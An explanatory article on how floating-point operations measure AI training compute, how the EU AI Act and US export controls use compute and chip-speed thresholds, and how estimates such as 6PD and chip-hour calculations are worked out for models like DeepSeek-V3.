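# Floating-point operations as a measure of AI training compute and as a legal threshold

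## What a floating-point operation is, and what training compute measures

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers stored in a form of scientific notation. A model's training compute is the total number of these operations used to train it, and it is the usual measure of a training run's size. It also serves as a legal threshold. Under the European Union's AI Act, general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) ordinarily face extra duties. A US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. Lawmakers chose this measure because more training compute has tended to produce more capable models.

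### Floating-point numbers and their precision

In scientific notation, 152,853.5 is written as 1.528535 × 10^5. A floating-point number likewise has a sign, a string of significant digits (the significand) and an exponent. It is called "floating" because changing the exponent moves the point left or right. Computers use base two instead of base ten. With only a few digits and an exponent, the format can express both the gap between two protons and the gap between two galaxies. But the significand has a fixed length, so results that need more digits are rounded.

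Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. To add 157 and 4.26, it lines up the decimal points, gets 161.26, and rounds to 1.61 × 10^2, losing the 0.26. This addition, including the rounding, is one floating-point operation. Multiplying the same two numbers is another, and the machine rounds the product from 668.82 to 6.69 × 10^2.

Numerical precision is the number of bits (ones and zeros) that a computer uses to store each number. Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?* explains that the common 32-bit format uses one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the significand. Fewer bits mean coarser rounding. For example, π is rounded to 3.1415927 at 32 bits, 3.140625 at 16 bits, 3.25 in one widely used 8-bit format and 3 in the usual 4-bit format. Developers do most training arithmetic at 16 bits or fewer because neural networks tolerate this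 rounding well and AI chips run faster at lower precision, roughly doubling their speed from 16 bits to 8.

The FLOP count doesn't depend on precision, so a multiplication counts as one FLOP whether it is done at 4 bits or 32 bits. The essay series *Transformative AI and Compute* notes that people also use the term loosely for arithmetic on whole numbers, which isn't floating-point. Heim and Koessler (2024) avoid this problem in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a defence of compute-based regulation, by using the word "operations".

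Chips usually carry out a multiplication and the addition that follows it as a single fused step. By convention that step is two FLOP, so counting it as one gives half the true total. In *The "Ideal" PyTorch FLOP Counter (with __torch_dispatch__)*, a thread on the PyTorch developers' forum, a user points out this error in a tool for counting operations. Doubling the tool's output brings it into line with another counter.

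### The total and the rate

FLOP measures the total number of operations performed, while the speed of a chip or data centre is a rate, measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Multiplying the rate by the running time gives the total. Heim and Koessler give the example of one A100, an Nvidia AI chip with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. Running at that speed for a week, or 604,800 seconds, it would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Some writers prefer the petaflop/s-day, which is also a total, despite the "/s" in its name. It is the number of operations a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs in a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

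FLOPS with a capital S traditionally means floating-point operations per second, while FLOPs with a small s can be the plural of FLOP, and so a total. Writers do not keep to this distinction. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a question for policy forecasters, has a threshold of 10^27 "computational operations (FLOPs)", which is a total. Sander (2026), in *Posts by Ben Sander*, on the chip maker AMD's blog, uses the same spelling in "Peak FLOPs" for the speed of a chip, which is a rate. Within one paragraph, Construction Physics introduces FLOPS as operations per second, calls this a common measure of AI models' computing power, and then switches to totals for the training of two OpenAI models.

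Confusing FLOP with FLOP/s in a law or a briefing can mislead readers about whom a rule covers. A training run of 10^26 FLOP is large but feasible, whereas a speed of 10^26 FLOP/s would require about 100 billion of Nvidia's H100 chips running at peak, far beyond anything that exists. A reader who sees "a threshold of 10^26 FLOPS" in a policy text, and takes the capital S in its traditional sense of "per second", will therefore conclude that the rule applies to nobody. Context does not always resolve the ambiguity, because some rules do set a threshold for speed. The 2023 US executive order had one threshold for total training compute and, as Heim and Koessler note, a separate one for the per-second capacity of computing clusters.

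Heim recommends writing FLOP for the number of operations and FLOP/s for the speed. The online discussion *Avoid the abbreviation FLOPs, use FLOP or FLOP/s instead* records this advice. One participant would also have technical documents state the number format.

### How training uses up operations

A neural network is a long series of simple calculations. Its parameters are adjustable numbers, and the largest language models have trillions of them, according to *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026) in the Italian magazine Internazionale. The software splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer of the network multiplies the incoming numbers by its parameters, adds up the products and passes the results on. The last layer produces a score for every token that could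 follow.

Training begins with the parameters at random values, so the first predictions are guesses. Then one cycle repeats. In the forward pass, the model takes a stretch of text and calculates its prediction of the next token. A formula compares the prediction with the token that really came next and yields an error. In the backward pass, the software works back from that error through the layers and calculates, for every parameter, whether a slight increase would make the error larger or smaller, and by how much. It then shifts every parameter a little in the direction that shrinks the error. (In practice developers run many passages through the model before each shift.)

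A toy model with a single parameter, w, goes through the same cycle. Its output is w times its input, and w starts at 0.5. The training data pairs an input of 2 with a correct output of 3. The forward pass gives 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is 2 too low, so the squared error is 4. The backward pass gives the slope of that error with respect to w, which is 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8. The minus sign means that raising w lowers the error. The update subtracts 0.05 times the slope from w, which moves it to 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. The same input now gives an output of 1.8, and the squared error falls to 1.44.

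That cycle took a few multiplications and additions. Training a large language model repeats it with trillions of parameters over trillions of tokens, and training compute grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens.

### Pre-training, post-training and inference

Most of this arithmetic has traditionally gone into pre-training, the long first run on broad data that gives a model its general abilities. Post-training follows, and includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning continues the training on smaller, more carefully chosen sets of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and the software adjusts the parameters to favour those that scored well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 announcement of the new model, credits both pre-training and reinforcement learning.

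Post-training used to require little compute relative to pre-training. Heim and Koessler put fine-tuning at around 1% of pre-training compute in the usual case and up to about 14% in the largest case they knew of, leaving aside one small robotics model. A year later, *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) for the European Commission's research centre, cited an estimate of about 20% for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model built for step-by-step reasoning. As the later stages grow, it matters more which stages a total includes. The EU uses "cumulative" training compute, which includes later training as well as pre-training, whereas Heim and Koessler would measure pre-training alone.

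Inference is the computation that a trained model performs each time it produces an output. It needs only the forward pass, so each token takes much less computation than in training, but a popular model runs continuously for months or years. Newer models also use more inference compute on hard questions, by working through long chains of reasoning before they answer. Inference on users' questions does not count as training compute, however much of it there is. The boundary is less clear in reinforcement learning, where the model must generate the answers that the scoring procedure rates, so a lot of inference-style computation happens during training. Erben and colleagues think the line between training and deployment is quickly disappearing.

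### Peak speed, utilisation and a worked conversion

Chip makers advertise a peak rate, the speed a chip would reach if all its arithmetic units did useful work in every clock cycle. No training run reaches this rate, in part because memory often cannot supply numbers to the arithmetic units fast enough. A big run is also too much for a single computer, so developers split the data among tens of thousands of chips, as Internazionale describes. Those chips have to exchange results, and the fast ones stand idle until the slow ones finish. Breakdowns and restarts also take up time. Sander therefore distinguishes three speeds for AMD's chips: the theoretical peak, the highest rate a chip sustains in tests on matrix multiplications of various sizes (the kind of arithmetic that dominates neural networks), and the rate it typically reaches.

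Peak figures can mislead even in comparisons between chips. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, built an index of how many requests a chip can serve at once when running AI agents. According to the Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the peak 8-bit speed of all AI chips sold to date grew 2.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while their estimated capacity for agent work grew 4.6-fold. The index accounts for memory, links between chips and support for low precision, and Nvidia's newest chips did much better on it than on peak arithmetic. But the index still overestimated performance in a check with one real model, where Nvidia's GB300 reached about half the calculated throughput. These figures concern inference. Training places different demands on the hardware, but memory and links between chips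 limit both.

Utilisation is the share of the peak that a training run achieves. Large language-model runs have commonly managed somewhere between 30% and 50%, so 40% is a fair round figure. With it, a legal threshold converts into machines and days. The H100, which came out in 2022 and still serves as the unit in which people size data centres, has a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits. For a run of 10^26 FLOP:

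- 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.40 ≈ 3.96 × 10^14 FLOP/s achieved by each chip
- 3.96 × 10^14 × 3,600 seconds ≈ 1.42 × 10^18 FLOP per chip-hour
- 10^26 ÷ (1.42 × 10^18) ≈ 70 million chip-hours
- 70 million ÷ 100,000 chips ≈ 700 hours, or about 29 days

Construction Physics describes a typical AI data centre as a cluster of 100,000 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes 7 million chip-hours, which is about three days on a cluster of that size or 29 days on 10,000 chips.

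The length of a run depends heavily on the assumptions. At 30% utilisation the larger run takes 39 days. At 8 bits, with double the peak and the original utilisation, it takes about 15. The total is 10^26 FLOP in every case, which is much of why the measure appeals to regulators, but nobody can work out from the total alone how long a run lasted or how many chips it used.

GPT-6 Astra gives a rough check on the method. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained it on 100,000 chips for 90 to 120 days, which is 216 to 288 million chip-hours. The article assumes $2.50 to $3.50 per chip-hour and puts the operating cost at $500 million to $1 billion. At those prices, the 70 million chip-hours above would cost $175 million to $245 million. If Astra's chips had been H100s at 40% utilisation, the total would be 3 to 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Internazionale's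 estimate is much higher, at nearly 10^27. Newer chips could explain the difference, since Nvidia's GB200 has about two and a half times the H100's peak at 16 bits, which raises the range to between 8 × 10^26 and 10^27. This is only mildly reassuring, because outsiders have to guess the utilisation and the precision, and a wrong guess about either could change the result by a factor of two.

### The scale of training runs

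Epoch AI's *Tracking Large-Scale AI Models* counted 11 models above 10^23 FLOP in 2020 and 81 by 2024. The first model above 10^25 FLOP was OpenAI's GPT-4, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. When the RAND Forecasting Initiative opened its question in September 2025, the largest known training run was xAI's Grok 4.

| Year | Model or milestone | Training compute (FLOP) | Source of the estimate |
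|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 11 models above this level | 10^23 | Epoch AI |
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 2.6 × 10^24 | Internazionale |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Internazionale |
| 2025 | Grok 4 | about 5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI |
| 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | nearly 10^27 | Internazionale |

The figures for named models are estimates, since the big AI companies do not publish the details of their training. For the 2019 model GPT-2, Construction Physics gives 2.3 × 10^21 FLOP and Internazionale gives 5 × 10^21. The Astra figure also has less support than its wide circulation suggests. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, gives the same number but takes it from the New York Times, and Epoch AI's own overview still lists Grok 4 as the largest known run.

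Errors of this size seem less serious given how fast training compute is growing. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold per year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. At that rate, a twofold error equals about five months of growth. Heim and Koessler likewise argue that the exact method of measurement is not critical, but it clearly matters for a model whose training compute is close to a legal threshold.

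## How the operations in a training run are counted

A developer can estimate a model's training compute from its design and the amount of training data, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission interprets the AI Act, allow either method. Both calculations are short, but deciding which computation to count toward a model is harder, and the Commission has disagreed with its expert advisers on several points of this question.

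### Counting from the model's design

The architecture-based estimate is C = 6PD, where C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six is the number of operations per parameter for each token. In a single layer with three inputs and two outputs, the number of parameters also happens to be six, because one parameter connects each input to each output.

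In the forward pass, a layer multiplies each parameter by one input and adds the product to a running sum for one output. These two operations come to 2 FLOP per parameter for each token.

In the backward pass, the software first calculates how the error would change with each of the layer's three inputs. It needs these slopes to adjust the parameters of the previous layer, which produced the inputs. Each parameter again takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which adds 12 FLOP. The software then calculates how the error would change with each of the six parameters. For each one, it multiplies an input by an error slope and adds the product to a running total for the batch (the group of passages that the model processes between adjustments), which takes another 12 FLOP.

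The layer has now used 36 FLOP on one token, or six per parameter, with two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. Multiplying six by the number of parameters, P, and the number of tokens, D, gives 6PD. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a language model for writing code, derives the six in the same way, and DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists the same three rounds of multiplication. For newer systems, *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) also puts the backward pass at about twice the FLOP of the forward pass.

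The formula leaves out the operations that adjust the parameters. These add little to the total because each adjustment takes only a few operations per parameter and happens once per batch. For most of DeepSeek-V3's pre-training, a batch held about 63 million tokens.

The Commission works several examples with unnamed models. One is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens:

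- 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

Another model has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.3 × 10^23 floating-point operations, so the smaller model took more training compute. The Commission likes the measure partly because it reflects both the size of the model and the amount of data in one number.

### Where the formula goes wrong

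Very long texts are one problem. Language models relate each token to the tokens before it in a step called attention. The work per token grows with the number of earlier tokens, although the number of parameters stays the same. *CWM* puts the extra training cost per token at six times the sequence length, times the model's width, times its number of layers. (The width is how many numbers represent each token inside the model.)

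In a standard design, the number of parameters, P, is about 12 × layers × width². The ratio of attention operations to the other 6P operations per token is therefore the sequence length divided by 12 times the width. For a model with a width of 7,168, attention adds about 5% at a sequence length of 4,096 tokens, 100% at 86,000 and 150% at 131,000. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) leaves attention out of its estimate because the widths of its models were far greater than a twelfth of the sequence length.

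The Commission cites that paper but seems to have miscopied the condition. In a footnote, it tells providers that the formula is safe if the number of *parameters* is much larger than a twelfth of the number of tokens in the context. A model with a billion parameters would pass that test even with a context of a hundred million tokens, so providers can't rely on the test to identify cases where attention dominates.

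The mistake has mattered little so far, because developers do most of their training on short sequences. Erben and colleagues checked the formula on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC). Most of the model's training used sequences of about 8,000 tokens, and about 5% used sequences of 131,000. The simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10^25 given by a detailed calculation.

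DeepSeek's long-context training took about five times as much chip time per token as its main run. After the main run, DeepSeek extended the model's context to 32,000 tokens and then to 128,000. These two phases took more than 4% of the chip-hours but covered about 126 billion tokens, less than 1% of the total, judging by the step counts and batch sizes. Some of the difference may be due to lower utilisation rather than extra arithmetic.

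The count of six FLOP per parameter per token also changes if a developer freezes some parameters, meaning that training doesn't update them. This is one way to add image input to a finished text model. The software doesn't need to calculate gradients for frozen parameters, so Erben and colleagues count four FLOP per token for each of them instead of six.

A far larger error can arise with models that use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 256 small sub-networks, the "experts", and a routing step picks eight of them for each token. (One more expert handles every token.) The model has 671 billion parameters in total, but only 37 billion are active for any one token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the two possible values of P give very different results:

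- Active parameters: 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP
- All parameters: 6 × (671 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP

DeepSeek-V3's training compute is a third of the EU's 10^25 threshold if only active parameters are counted, and six times the threshold if all parameters are counted. The first figure is correct, because an expert that the router doesn't select for a token does no arithmetic on it. Erben and colleagues say that P, the parameter count in the formula, should be the number of active parameters. The Commission defines P as the total number of parameters but offers the formula only for "dense" models, in which every parameter works on every token. Applying that definition to DeepSeek-V3, which is not dense, would wrongly put it above the threshold.

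### Counting from the chips

The hardware-based estimate is C = N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L is the running time in seconds, H is the peak speed of each chip in FLOP/s and U is the utilisation. If a developer mixes types of chip, the Commission asks for a weighted average of their peak speeds. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results.

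In the Commission's example, the developer of a small language model reported 370,000 chip-hours on H100s. The Commission assumes a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s and a utilisation of 50%:

- 370,000 × 3,600 seconds ≈ 1.33 × 10^9 chip-seconds
- 1.33 × 10^9 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP

The Commission's worked example gives 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which looks too high. The model has about a billion parameters, so by the other formula it would have needed about 108 trillion training tokens. None of the Commission's other language-model examples used more than 36 trillion. With that many tokens, this model would have needed about 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP, so the Commission's figure may be too high by a factor of three or more. Either the chips ran well below 50% utilisation or the reported hours included work other than training the model.

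Utilisation is the least certain of the four terms. Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%, so an outsider's guess can be wrong by a factor of three. The Commission's annex does not define "GPU utilisation". Monitoring software often uses the phrase for the share of time a chip is active at all, which can be close to 100% while most of the arithmetic units wait for data.

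Developers can measure utilisation, but their usual calculation depends on the first method. They multiply the tokens processed per second by the operations per token, then divide by the combined peak speed of the chips. If they take 6P as the operations per token and put the resulting utilisation into N × L × H × U, the chips, hours and peak speed cancel out, leaving 6PD. Agreement between the two methods is then no evidence that either is right. An independent figure would require operation counts recorded on the chips.

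Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models in Epoch AI's database whose developers had disclosed enough to use both. The estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. The researchers prefer the hardware method for regulation because it is simple and doesn't require developers to reveal a model's design. It also automatically counts the operations used by unusual training techniques. But chip logs don't separate one technique from another, so they are a poor basis for a rule that includes some techniques and excludes others. They also can't cover computation on other companies' machines, for example when a developer generates training data with a closed model over the internet.

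### DeepSeek-V3 by its chip-hours

DeepSeek reported 2.664 million chip-hours of pre-training, or about 54 days on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips but the same peak speeds. Dividing the architecture-based total by the chip time gives the speed that each chip achieved:

- 2.664 million × 3,600 seconds ≈ 9.6 × 10^9 chip-seconds
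- 3.3 × 10^24 ÷ (9.6 × 10^9) ≈ 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip
- 35% of the 16-bit peak, or 17% of the 8-bit peak

Both percentages are plausible. Counting all 671 billion parameters would imply that each chip ran at 6.2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, which is impossible because it is three times the chip's 8-bit peak. The chip-hours are therefore consistent only with the smaller count.

Which peak to use is less clear. DeepSeek did most of its matrix multiplication at 8 bits but kept attention and some other steps at higher precision, so neither peak fits the whole run. This hardly matters to DeepSeek, which knows how many tokens it processed, but an outsider who has only the chip-hours must choose a peak and guess a utilisation to match. Erben and colleagues advise a cautious assumption: when a chip handles work in different number formats, use the peak for the smallest format. With that peak and the Commission's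 50% utilisation, the estimate for DeepSeek-V3 is just below 10^25 operations.

The table lists the estimates. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses its own cost formulas to predict about 2.5 million chip-hours, compared with the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported for all stages. Another estimate adds attention to the basic formula, which raises the result by about 14% based on the published dimensions. DeepSeek-V3's attention layers do more work than the standard ratio implies because their combined width is greater than that of the rest of the model.

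| Way of counting DeepSeek-V3 | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* | 2.9 × 10^24 |
| 6PD with active parameters | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 6PD with active parameters, plus attention | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| All chip-hours, 16-bit peak, 40% utilisation | 4.0 × 10^24 |
| All chip-hours, 8-bit peak, 50% utilisation | 9.9 × 10^24 |
| 6PD with all parameters (wrong) | 6.0 × 10^25 |

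The first four estimates agree within a factor of 1.4, which is also the average gap between methods in the JRC study. The fifth is three times the basic count, though each of its inputs looks reasonable on its own.

### What the EU counts

All of these estimates cover only DeepSeek's official training run. Under recital 111 of the AI Act, however, cumulative training compute includes the compute used for everything a developer does before release to make the model more capable, including producing synthetic data. In its guidelines, the Commission turned this into a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

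For models below the systemic-risk class, the Commission uses a narrower definition that covers only compute contributing directly to parameter updates. One model can therefore have two official totals. The narrower total determines whether the model passes 10^23 FLOP, the level above which the Commission usually treats a model as general-purpose, and the wider total determines whether it passes 10^25 FLOP.

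The wide total always includes the forward and backward passes that lead to parameter updates, both during and after pre-training. It also includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data, which is model-written training material that the public cannot access. Discarded samples count too, so if a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the total includes the compute for all 100.

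Counting the compute used to generate synthetic training data, including discarded samples, can put a model over the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. For a model with P parameters, generating a token takes a forward pass, or about 2P FLOP, and training on it takes about 6P. Suppose a model of the same size generates ten samples for every one the developer keeps. Each kept token then takes 20P FLOP to generate and 6P to train on. If a quarter of the training tokens are produced this way, the average compute per training token rises from 6P to 11P. A run that uses 6 × 10^24 FLOP for parameter updates would then total 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

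Providers must also count the operations used to train any existing weights (parameters) that they build into a model. This applies when they merge or average several models, and when they start training from an earlier model's weights.

The Commission then lists computation that providers may leave out:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible, because a provider may be unable to tell it from other public data
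- evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and other purely diagnostic work
- research that improves the model only through lessons that people learn from it, and experiments in synthetic data that fail
- training the parent model in distillation
- training auxiliary models, such as reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning
- recalculating activations to save memory

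Several of these exclusions leave out a lot of arithmetic. Activations are the intermediate results of the forward pass, which the software needs again in the backward pass. Storing them uses scarce memory, so developers often discard some and recalculate them. Recalculating all of them takes another forward pass, which raises the work from 6P to 8P operations per token. A provider that counts every operation on its chips would then have to subtract a quarter of its total to exclude the recalculation.

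According to its report, DeepSeek tested two design choices by training four versions of a model with 20.9 billion active parameters, two on 540 billion tokens each and two on 578 billion each. By the 6PD formula, the four runs used 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP, equal to about 8% of the compute used in the final training run. The EU rules exclude these experiments because they contributed to DeepSeek-V3 only through what the engineers learned. DeepSeek's published chip-hours also exclude prior research.

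The figure for DeepSeek-V3 may also leave out operations that the rules count. DeepSeek improved the model's reasoning through distillation, training it on answers generated by its R1 models. R1's own training is exempt because R1 is the parent model. But if the answers were private, the forward passes that produced them belong in DeepSeek-V3's total, and DeepSeek's table of chip-hours has no separate entry for them. This probably made no practical difference, because the model was far below the threshold and its post-training took only 5,000 chip-hours.

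Reinforcement learning is harder to classify. A developer may run the main model alongside a reward model and a value model, which predicts the reward. The operations can be estimated from ratios in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*. If all three models are the same size, each token of an answer takes about 2P operations to write, 2P to score, 6P to train the main model and 6P to train the value model. The Commission counts writing the token and training the main model, which make up half of the 16P total. It explicitly exempts training the value model. Its list of exemptions also includes training reward models but not running them. The general rule suggests that running them counts, though providers could reasonably disagree.

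All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision. A provider's estimate must be, in its best judgement, accurate to within 30%, which allows for forecasts made before training ends. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have a true total of 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold, and still be within the margin. Providers must also document their method, their assumptions and the uncertainty.

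The European Commission does not appear to have revised these rules. Its web page for the guidelines lists only the version of 18 July 2025. A July 2026 bulletin from the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates the general-purpose guidelines 18 July 2026, which is probably a misprint.

### The JRC framework and its hard cases

Erben and colleagues had instead proposed counting a computation only if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. They reason that output any developer could reuse, such as a standard dataset, is a shared resource and not an investment in one model.

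They would also have providers report both a hardware-based and an architecture-based estimate, and use an average of the two. They specify the geometric mean in the main text of their study and the harmonic mean in its annex, but when the estimates differ by the typical factor of 1.4, the two means differ by only about 1%. They would let providers skip detailed tracking of minor operations that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks for them.

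| Computation | Counts for the Commission? | Counts for Erben and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter updates, including fine-tuning | Yes | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data | Yes, with discarded samples | Only if the data depend on the model's current state |
| Generating public synthetic data | No | No, if others can reuse it |
| Failed experiments | No | No |
| Training a distillation parent | No | No |
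| Training a reward model | No | No, unless the two models train each other |
| Combining trained models into a mixture of experts | Yes, for all of them | Only for the largest |

The biggest practical disagreement is over synthetic data. Erben and colleagues would exclude it if it is reusable, partly because it is hard to tell from a dataset which model generated it. They also want companies that generate their data to be treated the same as companies that buy it. But they concede that recital 111 lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count, and the Commission followed the recital. Oddly, because the Commission distinguishes between public and private data, its rule, read literally, would let the developer in the earlier example bring its total back down from 1.1 × 10^25 to 6 × 10^24 FLOP by publishing the data, without changing the model.

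Counting only parameter updates would miss more than 99% of the compute used to train AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind presented in 2017. The program learned entirely by playing against itself. Before each move it searched through possible continuations, which took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, and it then trained on the result, which took about 10^11. Erben and colleagues would include the search, because the positions it produced were useful mainly to that version of the program at that moment. The Commission's wide definition would also include it, because the games are private synthetic data. AlphaGo Zero falls outside the rules because it is not a general-purpose model, but language models that learn from their own attempts at a problem train in a similar way.

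The study's second hard case is Tülu 405B, a model from the research institute AllenAI that learned from other models' answers and grades. It went through direct preference optimisation, a form of post-training that uses pairs of better and worse answers. First, outside models and an early version of Tülu answer a set of prompts. Another model, such as GPT-4o, grades the answers, and the developer uses the grades to form the pairs. The early version of Tülu then calculates the probability it assigns to each answer. Finally, the model in training does the same and adjusts its parameters to favour the better answers.

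Erben and colleagues would count only the last two steps, because the prompts, answers and grades could be used to train any model, whereas the early version's probabilities are of no use to anyone else. These two steps take 8 FLOP per parameter per token, six for training and two for the early version's forward pass. On 150 million tokens, that is about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, a tiny fraction of the roughly 4 × 10^25 used in the original training run. If the data were private, the Commission would also want the compute for writing the answers to be counted. AllenAI could only guess how much of that compute was used by outside models it reached through another company's interface, since it has no access to the hardware and, in some cases, doesn't know the number of parameters.

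For models assembled from other models, the two counts can differ by a factor of ten. If a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture of experts, the Commission's rule on existing weights gives 10^26. Erben and colleagues would use the largest of the ten and report 10^25, because combining models in this way does not necessarily create new abilities. They admit that a developer could exploit this to hide compute by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones, but they had seen no evidence of anyone doing so. The Commission's rule closes that loophole, though its count probably overstates what such a model can do.

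The rule of equal counting also becomes hard to apply if developers stop using ordinary multiplication. BitNet, an experimental design, stores each weight in a single bit and replaces most multiplications with additions and simple binary steps. Erben and colleagues suggest that the coefficient in 6PD could then fall as low as 0.16. They base that figure on the energy the operations use, which is about 38 times less than at 16 bits, rather than on the number of operations. This is hard to reconcile with their own recommendation to count all operations equally at any precision. With their coefficient, a model that would count as 10^25 FLOP under the usual formula would count as about 2.7 × 10^23, even with the same number of parameters and the same training data.

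## Legal limits on the speed of chips and computing clusters

Training compute is a total for a particular training run, but a chip's speed is a property of the hardware, so a government can regulate it before anyone trains a model. The United States has restricted computer exports by speed for decades and now does the same for AI chips. A 2023 executive order also set a speed threshold for whole computing clusters.

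### Why the early limits kept rising

In the 1990s, the US government rated computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Exporters needed a licence to sell machines with high ratings to countries such as China and Russia. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's auditors, notes that the rating measured raw speed, not performance on any particular task.

Ordinary computers soon reached speeds that had once been exceptional, so presidents kept raising the limit. For civilian buyers in China, it rose from 7,000 MTOPS in 1996 to 28,000 in August 2000 and 190,000 in January 2002. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) counted seven revisions since 1993, which together raised the limit almost a thousandfold. The last increase came before computers that fast were widely sold. The White House had named ten companies that would be selling servers of about that speed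 by early 2002, but GAO found that only one of them made such a server.

The limit also applied to each machine separately, so buyers could exceed it by linking machines together. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, two and a half times the limit at the time. Officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory said that such clusters were harder to run than to build, because operators had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. The State Department thought clusters had made the controls unworkable, but an October 2001 Defense Department analysis concluded that a cluster could not match a single fast machine.

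In April 2006, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, replaced MTOPS with "adjusted peak performance". BIS's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) explains that the old formula overrated ordinary processors compared with vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers. Exporters also sometimes needed a manufacturer's confidential design details to calculate it. The new formula takes the peak rate of 64-bit additions and multiplications and multiplies it by 0.9 for vector processors or 0.3 for all others. The result is in weighted teraFLOPS (WT), or trillions of weighted operations per second. For an ordinary processor that runs at 2.6 GHz and produces two results per cycle:

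- 2.6 × 10^9 × 2 = 5.2 × 10^9 FLOP/s, or 0.0052 trillion
- 0.0052 × 0.3 = 0.00156 WT

A Cray XT3 supercomputer with 4,096 of these processors on a special-purpose network rates 6.39 WT. The same processors in four-processor servers connected by ordinary Ethernet rate only 0.00624 WT, because the formula counts a single server. In effect, BIS had stopped trying to control clusters of ordinary machines.

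The formula is also poorly suited to AI. A chip that can't do 64-bit arithmetic scores zero, however fast it is at the 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic that developers use to train models.

### Total processing performance

In October 2022, BIS created category 3A090 for advanced chips. It covered chips whose speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits, was at least 4,800, and which could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Nvidia then designed the A800 for China, with the A100's arithmetic speed but slower links of 400 gigabytes per second. It adapted the H100 in the same way to make the H800.

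BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap a year later. BIS had learned that some chips outside the limits could train models nearly as well as those inside them, and it dropped the condition about links. Companies had also complained that there were several ways to calculate a chip's speed, so BIS defined a new measure, total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

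MacTOPS is the number of fused multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. Each step counts as two operations, hence the 2. The first two terms together are therefore the peak speed on a chip's data sheet. For the H100:

- At 16 bits: 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800
- At 8 bits: 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

Either way, the H100's score is more than three times the 4,800 threshold. Without the bit length, its score would double if the 8-bit speed were used instead of the 16-bit speed. The chip would then exceed a limit of 1,500 trillion operations per second at its 8-bit speed but not at its 16-bit speed. Multiplying by the bit length cancels the difference, because halving the bits roughly doubles the speed. If a chip's scores still differ between formats, the highest one counts.

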